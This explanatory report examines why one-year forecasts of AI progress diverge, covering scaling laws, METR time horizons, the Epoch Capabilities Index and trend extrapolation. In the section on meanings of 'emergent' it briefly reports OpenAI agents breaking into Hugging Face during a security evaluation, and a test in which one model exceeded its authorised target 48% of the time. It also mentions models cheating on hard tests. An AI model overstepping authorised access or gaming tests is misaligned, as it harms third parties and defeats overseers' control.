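# Why one-year forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, and why new AI behaviour is hard to predict

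## What is being predicted, and how AI progress is measured

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems will become and how they will behave. Most forecasts now concern large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many cover only the next year or so. Governments want forecasts to help them time rules and safeguards, and companies want them before committing money to data centres. Forecasters work largely from the same public data, but on some measures their forecasts differ by an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) or more.

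A forecast of AI progress can be about how capable the next models will be overall or about which particular abilities and behaviours they will show. Someone could correctly predict that next year's model will be much better at programming without foreseeing that it will also cheat on hard tests.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Developers feed it text, and at each point the function outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers don't enter facts by hand. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains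 in a primer on emergent capabilities that programmers specify the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the finished model can do.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better. It is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next word. A loss of 3.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 33 for the correct word, and a loss of 2.3 to about 1 in 10.

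Models go through post-training after they are trained to predict text. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Post-training can greatly change what a model does on tasks, but the text-prediction loss does not measure that change.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to compute, model size or data. For compute a common form is

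L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

where C is training compute and L the loss. The constant c is a floor: text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute brings the loss to zero. The constant a sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and b sets how fast the gap closes. Take some invented values, a = 2, b = 0.1 and c = 1.5, and count compute in multiples of a small first run:

| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
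| 1 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 2.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. The fourth increase takes a thousand times as much extra compute as the first but lowers the loss by only about 0.2, compared with 0.41 for the first.

A developer can fit the curve to cheap training runs and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. CSET describes the improvement in text prediction as smooth and predictable, although later work has replaced the exact trend reported in one of the first papers to fit such a curve to modern language models. But the formula can't be used to predict what a model with a loss of 2.50 can do that a model with a loss of 2.76 cannot.

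### From compute to usefulness

Getting from a budget to a useful product takes several steps, and a forecast can go wrong at each of them.

The first step runs from inputs (compute, data and algorithms) to loss. Compute is the easiest input to count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But how much of that capacity a company will use for one training run is a business decision, which scaling laws don't cover. Algorithmic progress means better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. In the formula, a method that halves the operations needed for a given loss has the same effect as doubling C. Forecasters can extend the past rate of such improvements,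 but they can't know what methods will be invented next year.

The relationship between loss and task scores is less regular. Models with lower loss do better at most tasks on average, but scores on individual tasks change unevenly. A common example is three-digit addition, which language models could barely do until they reached a certain size and then improved at abruptly. Some gains also occur without a change in loss. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics without further training.

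The last step, from scores to practical usefulness, may be the hardest to forecast, as CSET suggests. Even measuring the usefulness of a finished model is slow. CSET's example is a RAND Corporation experiment on whether language models help people plan biological attacks, in which groups with and without a model spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans. The results came almost a year after the release of GPT-4. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capability ranking.

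The size of that last gap is disputed, and some estimates are large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, for the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, estimates converted from benchmark results were 33 times as long as the figure from real work inside OpenAI. These measures therefore differ by more than an order of magnitude before anyone makes a forecast.

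Experts often forecast different steps of this chain without saying so. A developer who says the next model's loss is predictable and a critic who says its usefulness is unpredictable can both be right. Errors also multiply from step to step, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two in the same direction at each of three steps is off by a factor of eight at the end.

### Three ways to put a number on progress

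A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually a percentage. Scores can rise very fast. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points...*, the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as recently as early 2026, and its successor Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement then reported 98% for its model, which leaves almost no room to measure anything better. Scores also depend on the testing setup. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra got 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard software, as the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026. And percentages on different tests can't be converted into each other. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of two well-known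 exams, where everyone knows which is harder but it's difficult to say by how much.

The time horizon is an attempt to get round that problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out in detail, goes like this. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent (a model with tools, able to act over many steps) then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t, in the form

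P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI can run unattended, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means about 50% success across two-hour tasks overall, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and security problems with clear success criteria, and METR compares the human times to those of a new hire with no background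 in the project.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, puts the longest time horizons at about a human work week, for models including GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with less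 than fourfold at the average pace from 2019 through 2025, which Cotra puts at a little under two doublings a year. Equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so a model can get a score without having taken every test. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126. Bogaart and colleagues report that the record as of November 2026 is 174, by Claude Fable 5.2, and that the previous high was 169, by GPT-6 Astra.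 Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. The points have no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 165 does not mean a model is 10% more capable. The index is useful for ranking models and for showing whether the pace of progress has changed.

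### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI use "emergent" for three quite different things, and arguments about whether emergence is real often come down to that.

In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it is hard to foresee by looking at the parts. Market prices and the behaviour of an ant colony are emergent in this sense. So is every ability of a neural network, because people design only the network's basic structure and the training algorithm. This definition therefore doesn't distinguish one ability from another.

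*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper mainly by researchers then at Google, gave "emergent" a narrower meaning, applying it to abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. CSET points out that the paper's argument also requires that the ability arrive suddenly and that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' scores, but the definition includes neither condition. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or partly a product of all-or-nothing scoring. Popular accounts have stretched the idea further. The television programme *60 Minutes*, for example, told viewers that AI systems were "teaching themselves" skills, which was never part of any scientific definition.

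People also use "emergent" for a model's tendency to do something its developers neither aimed for nor foresaw. This use of the word concerns what a model does rather than what it is able to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Informed by that incident, OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the newer and more capable model, did so 0% of the time. A good forecast of the increase in ability would therefore have been little help in predicting the drop in this unwanted behaviour.

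From here on, this report uses "emergent ability" only in the narrower sense of an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that the smaller models' scores did not predict. This sense matters when asking whether abilities appear suddenly and whether small models can be used to predict what large ones will do. The report calls tendencies that developers did not foresee "unexpected behaviour".

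### Who makes the forecasts

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can see their own scaling curves and unreleased models, so they are best placed to forecast the loss of a planned training run. But they also have products to sell, and outsiders can rarely check the data behind their broader predictions.

Independent evaluators, chiefly METR and Epoch AI, test models and extrapolate the trends in their scores. They usually give their forecasts as ranges. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

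Academic researchers more often study how measures of AI progress relate to one another than make forecasts. Examples include Fithian's reanalysis of time horizons and the dispute over emergent abilities. Some also work on forecasting. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley has held real-money competitions on future benchmark scores for several years.

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions. They are good at assigning probabilities to precisely worded questions, and most are not AI specialists. A typical question about AI names a benchmark, a score and a date, so they mostly predict task scores and events in the world, and rarely a model's loss.

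Scenario writers forecast a sequence of events, month by month or year by year. The best known are the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*. Their forecasts cover every step from compute to real-world effects, and include a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves the next AI systems.

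## How the choice of measure changes the size of a year's gain

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 24 points. Over the same interval, the 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase or nearly six doublings, according to METR's revised estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). On this evidence, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four ECI points, so a gain of 14 points, the index's recent yearly average, corresponds to about an elevenfold increase in time horizon. Two forecasters who expect the same models next year could therefore publish very different figures, one predicting a 14-point gain and the other an elevenfold increase.

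### The arithmetic of doubling times

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A small change in d can greatly change the yearly factor, especially when d is small. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 6 raises a year's growth from 3.3-fold to 4-fold, while shortening it from 3 months to 2 raises growth from 16-fold to 64-fold.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
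|---|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving software | 20 months | 1.5-fold |
| METR's software tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Practice papers for a US school mathematics contest | 3 months | 16-fold |
| Fastest rate among reasoning and software benchmarks | 2 months | 64-fold |

The 7-month figure comes from METR's original paper and the 3.6-month figure from Faisal's article. The other three come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the method to existing benchmarks in other fields. The largest yearly gain in the table is more than 40 times the smallest, even though every row measures a time horizon. Someone thinking of driving and someone thinking of contest mathematics can therefore differ by an order of magnitude about "AI progress" while agreeing on all the facts.

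Misquoting a doubling time can also greatly change the implied gain over a year. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but the paper gives seven months for the whole period and only suggests a faster pace from 2024. A four-month doubling time would mean eightfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for seven months.

The figures in the bottom rows are the least reliable. METR had no human times for many of these benchmarks and had to estimate them. For one set of programming problems, it used the times one researcher remembered from practising for job interviews. Where only an overall score was public, METR had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. It calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. Benchmarks also take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, so progress may be unusually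 fast in fields that have them.

METR calculated the driving figure differently. It counted an hour of driving without the driver having to take over as success at an hour-long task, and took the distances from a website where Tesla owners log their trips. METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for a comparison.

AI can be far behind in one field and still improve there as fast as in others. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tests of operating a computer through its screen than in mathematics or programming. The horizons were doubling at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Forecasts of next year's growth factor would therefore be similar across these fields, even though forecasts of which tasks a model can complete would differ greatly.

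### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

METR's method starts from how long people take to complete tasks, which is expensive to measure. For its original paper, METR used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

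The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steeply its success falls with task length. On METR's original tasks, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. The odds of failure are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 1 to 4 at the 80% horizon, a fourfold drop. That drop takes about 2.3 halvings of task length, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR found the same ratio in its data.

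By the same arithmetic, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or less than four minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The success threshold greatly affects what a model can be trusted with but has very little effect on the growth rate. If every model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, both horizons double at the same pace. An error that multiplies all the horizons by a constant also leaves the doubling time unchanged. When METR gave outside contractors some problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. Time horizons measured against the staff would be far shorter but would double just as often.

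METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through to the final results, and every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

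A constant error still shifts forecast dates. If measured horizons are ten times too long, a milestone arrives 3.3 doublings later than the trend implies. That delay is almost two years if horizons double every 7 months and one year if they double every 3.6 months.

The choice of tasks doesn't cancel in this way. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The estimated time horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 54 times as long as GPT-4's to 91 times as long, though neither model had changed. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

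The new tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, raising the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The starting date makes a bigger difference. METR's doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019 (3.6-fold yearly growth), 131 days from 2023 (6.9-fold) and 89 days from 2024 (about 17-fold). Whether growth has sped up is disputed, but a forecaster has to choose a starting date before extending the trend line.

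### Why the error bars widened in 2026

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it had few such tasks left. Its enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. METR used estimates for the rest.

When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data cover only the upper part of its success curve. The task length at which it would succeed half the time is then near or beyond the longest task, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of about four. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the upper end was more than twelve times the lower. Cotra pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours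 at least some of the time. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

An interval that wide is a serious problem for one-year forecasts. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year's growth is tenfold, which is less than the uncertainty about where Opus 4.6 stood at release. Even a forecaster who knew the exact pace of progress would not have known what starting value to use. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help, although Kinniment and colleagues say in its title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

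### A tenfold increase is not always the same step

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data rather than imposing a straight line, and used the same shape for all the models.

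The fitted line is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI. That is why the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less extra ability than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. The new curves were more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024 more than it changes any current figure.

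The analysis doesn't overturn the exponential trend. Release dates aren't used in the fitting, so the method doesn't force the points to rise exponentially, but Nguyen and Fithian accept that they do. The analysis also produced an ability score for each model that wasn't converted to minutes. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with a somewhat misleading axis label.

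The finding matters more for the future, because nobody knows how human time relates to difficulty for tasks that take weeks or months. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, time horizons would shoot up with little change in ability, and observers would probably report a dramatic acceleration. Time horizons would seem to stall over a steep stretch. Anyone who extends the 3.6-month doubling time for another year assumes that the line relating human time to difficulty stays roughly straight.

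In some fields, the time a task takes a human is hardly related to its difficulty. A question about a long film, for example, may need no more steps than a question about a short clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If video length were used as the measure of human time, the model would have a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR did not consider meaningful.

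### Does any measure have equal units?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability, including time horizons, has equal units. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale whose units mean the same thing throughout. Celsius is such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Measuring how many times better a model is also requires a true zero. Celsius doesn't have one, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

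Lewis argues that test scores can indicate who is better without showing by how much. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, even if the test is a fairly loose guide to mathematical ability. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first person is 50% better at maths. That would require an almost exact relationship between score and ability, which AI benchmarks don't have.

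Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. If hours were units of capability, the step between those two models would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. Lewis suggests that the curve is exponential largely because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability. The percentage of METR's tasks that models solve has risen in a much straighter line, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the time horizon.

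One reply is to count doublings instead of hours. METR's chart often does this by using a logarithmic axis. Each doubling then counts as an equal step, and the absurd comparison between the two Claude models disappears. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is evidence that doublings aren't equal steps either, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

The ECI avoids multiples altogether, which makes it a good test of the argument. Epoch AI's formula is

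score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit below scores 27% and a model two units above scores 88%. Epoch AI fits this formula to all the benchmark scores together.

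The spacing of ECI points therefore depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of this shape. Lewis notes that other shapes fit the data about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. The overall picture would change little, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. That correlation supports the order of the models, but it is also a reason to doubt that the distances between them add much information.

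The zero of the ECI is arbitrary too. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later changed the scale so that it scored 150, so percentage gains on the index are meaningless. Changing the scale does not affect the ratio of one gain to another. If the curve has the right shape, it makes sense to say that 14 points a year is more than twice the earlier pace of 6. Lewis is wary even of this comparison because benchmark makers design new tests to separate the latest models from one another, and a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

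The argument is convincing against claims such as "AI will be ten times more capable next year", which have no definite meaning. It is much weaker against forecasts of a particular measurement. For example, "The best 50% time horizon on METR's tasks will exceed 100 hours by next December" will turn out true or false whatever units we choose for capability. Problems arise when people compare that forecast with one about ECI points, or treat either as a forecast of how much more useful AI will be.

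### Why percentage scores mislead near the ends

Benchmark percentages have fixed ends, which produces the S-curve. Epoch AI explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. A benchmark is useful for comparing models only when they fall between these extremes. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model that gains one unit of capability at a time goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Equal steps in capability therefore raise the score by anywhere from 3 to 23 percentage points.

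METR's own tasks show this well, because they combine three sets of very different difficulty. A later version of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives average success rates for each set:

| Model | Tasks under a minute | Tasks from a minute to 30 hours | Eight-hour research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
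| GPT-4 | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 the score rose by 30 points on the shortest tasks and by 1 point on the middle set. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet it rose by 2 points on the shortest tasks and by 35 on the middle set. Someone who watched only the shortest tasks would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped after GPT-3.5. On the research tasks, no model scored above 2% until 2024.

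Forecasters who add last year's gain in percentage points to this year's score tend to underestimate progress on new, hard benchmarks and overestimate it on old ones. If a score has just risen from 5% to 12%, adding another 7 points gives 19%, but an equal gain in capability would bring it to 27%, and the one after that to 50%. If a score has risen from 50% to 73%, adding another 23 points gives 96%, but an equal gain in capability would bring it only to 88%. Adding 23 points a second time gives 119%, which is impossible. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the latest rise, from 88% to 98%, was only 10 points, but on the S-curve it was nearly half as large as a rise from 10% to 88%.

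A better method is to forecast the gain in capability and then convert it back into a percentage. This works poorly close to 100%, where a tiny change in score stands for a large change in capability. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapted software. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds are 1.7 successes per failure with the standard software and 999 with the adapted software. By this measure, changing the software made a bigger difference than a climb from 1% to 62.7% would, because it multiplied the odds by almost 600 rather than about 170. But the factor of 600 is very imprecise, since a score of 99.8% would have halved the adapted software's odds. For the same model on the same test, a forecaster who starts from the standard software's score can still predict a gain of up to 37 points, while one who starts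 from the adapted software's score can predict at most a tenth of a point.

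## The case for extending the trend

The simplest forecast of next year's AI extends the trend in the last few years' scores. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models were gaining about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The top score then was 154, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. Another year at that pace gives a forecast of 169 for November 2026. The actual record that month was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2. The forecast was five points too low, or about four months of progress. Measured in time horizons, it was too low by a factor of about 2.4.

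The argument for extending the trend is that forecasters don't need to know what causes progress. Between 2022 and 2026 developers enlarged their training runs, then taught models to reason at length, then greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The best score on the index kept rising fairly steadily throughout, with one clear change of pace. When gains from one method shrank, larger gains from another offset them, and a single failed project barely affects an index that combines dozens of benchmarks and several companies. The steadiness isn't built into the index, because the calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute. Someone who expects a stall or an explosion next year has to explain why the mix of setbacks and inventions will differ from that of recent years.

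Epoch AI also tested the method from the least favourable starting point it could find. In the December 2025 paper that set out the mathematics of the index, it extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared. The forecast only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

### Did progress speed up?

A forecaster who extends a trend has to decide which trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for changes of pace in four measures:

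- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each set of data. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Others were straight lines with a break, curves that bend upwards gently, and exponentials. The fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date and so represents the idea of a technological "singularity".

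A flexible curve can always be made to fit old data, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024, recorded how far each curve missed the later scores, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI then checked whether leaving out any single model would have changed which curve did best.

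Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictor across those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast.

This is good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 onwards is wrong, but weaker evidence that the two lines can forecast progress, because nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI also notes that, within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers began to use more reinforcement learning and spend more computing power on each answer.

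WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained them. That could explain the steady pace, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes in pace. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. A trend fitted to them may therefore overstate progress in other areas.

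The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on the ECI, where the pace rose by 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon, where it rose by 40%. The first reasoning models came out between those dates, in September. The earlier ECI pace, about 8 points a year, is also uncertain because the scores behind it are imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, which is wider than two years of progress at that pace.

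### Curves that agree about the past

Epoch AI found that the pair of lines did best overall, but several upward-bending curves did about as well on individual measures, so it could not settle on a precise growth rate. That uncertainty matters a lot for a one-year forecast. The table shows three invented curves on a scale like the ECI's, with year 2 as the present.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Hyperbola |
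|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 146 | 146 |
| 1 | 160 | 158 | 157 |
| 2 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| 3 | 188 | 196 | 202 |

For two years the three curves stay within about 3 points of each other. That gap is hard to distinguish from measurement error, since the interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone is 7 points wide. A year later the hyperbola is 14 points above the straight line. At about four points per doubling, two forecasters who fitted the same data about equally well would predict time horizons that differ by a factor of eleven.

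Even people who agree on a straight line can differ somewhat in their forecasts. Epoch AI's December 2025 paper gave a 95% confidence interval for the slope. Using the paper's own conversion, time horizons would grow about fivefold in a year at the low end of that interval and about twelvefold at the high end.

Forecasts also vary with the starting date of the trend. Applying the pace from before April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score would have given a forecast of 162 for November 2026, 12 points below the actual record. Epoch AI tested how quickly a forecaster could notice a change of pace by simulating data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With a realistic amount of noise, its method detected the change within two or three months. But when the simulated data contained no change, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who switches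 to a steeper line at the first sign of acceleration will therefore often be wrong, but waiting for certainty means using a line that is too shallow for months.

Whether progress is "accelerating" also depends on the scale, as Lewis points out, because a straight line in Epoch AI's analysis of time horizons is exponential growth when measured in hours.

### One jump, several forecasts

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. A line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error.

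One reading was that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-off. The model reportedly belonged to a new class larger than Opus, and a company can only move up a size occasionally. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research rather than to help from AI. Opus 4.7 gave this reading only weak support. It fell on the old trend line, but it was a smaller model that scored below Mythos Preview, so its result is little evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

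The other reading was that Anthropic had reached a new pace. The estimate of that pace depended on where the new trend line began. Anthropic calculated 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 67.4 with a break one release later, at Opus 4.6.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, explored what the second reading would mean for time horizons. The author estimated from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, and converted the difference into a rise in time horizon from roughly 12 hours to 87. The author then assumed a roughly threefold speed-up, between Anthropic's two estimates, which would shorten the doubling time from three months to one, or 4,096-fold growth in a year. The author calculated that AI would then be able to complete tasks that take a person more than five working years by the end of 2026. The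 author thought this unlikely, though not impossible, and expected Mythos Preview to turn out to be an outlier.

Later scores provide a check on the readings. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on figures Anthropic released in December, gives an AECI of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The forecasts below start from the April figures and assume Anthropic has not changed the scale since.

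| Reading in April 2026 | Points a year | Forecast for 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the old line | 13.6 | 163 |
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 13.6 | 169 |
| New pace, break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 178 |
| New pace, break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 201 |

The third forecast was almost exactly right, and both versions of the one-off reading were much too low. The third would have been hard to pick in advance, because it and the fourth came from the same few models. The new pace also didn't carry over to time horizons. Faisal reports that the longest in November were about a human work week, so the forecast based on a one-month doubling time was too high by roughly two orders of magnitude. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, which is longer than the three months that the author took as the old rate.

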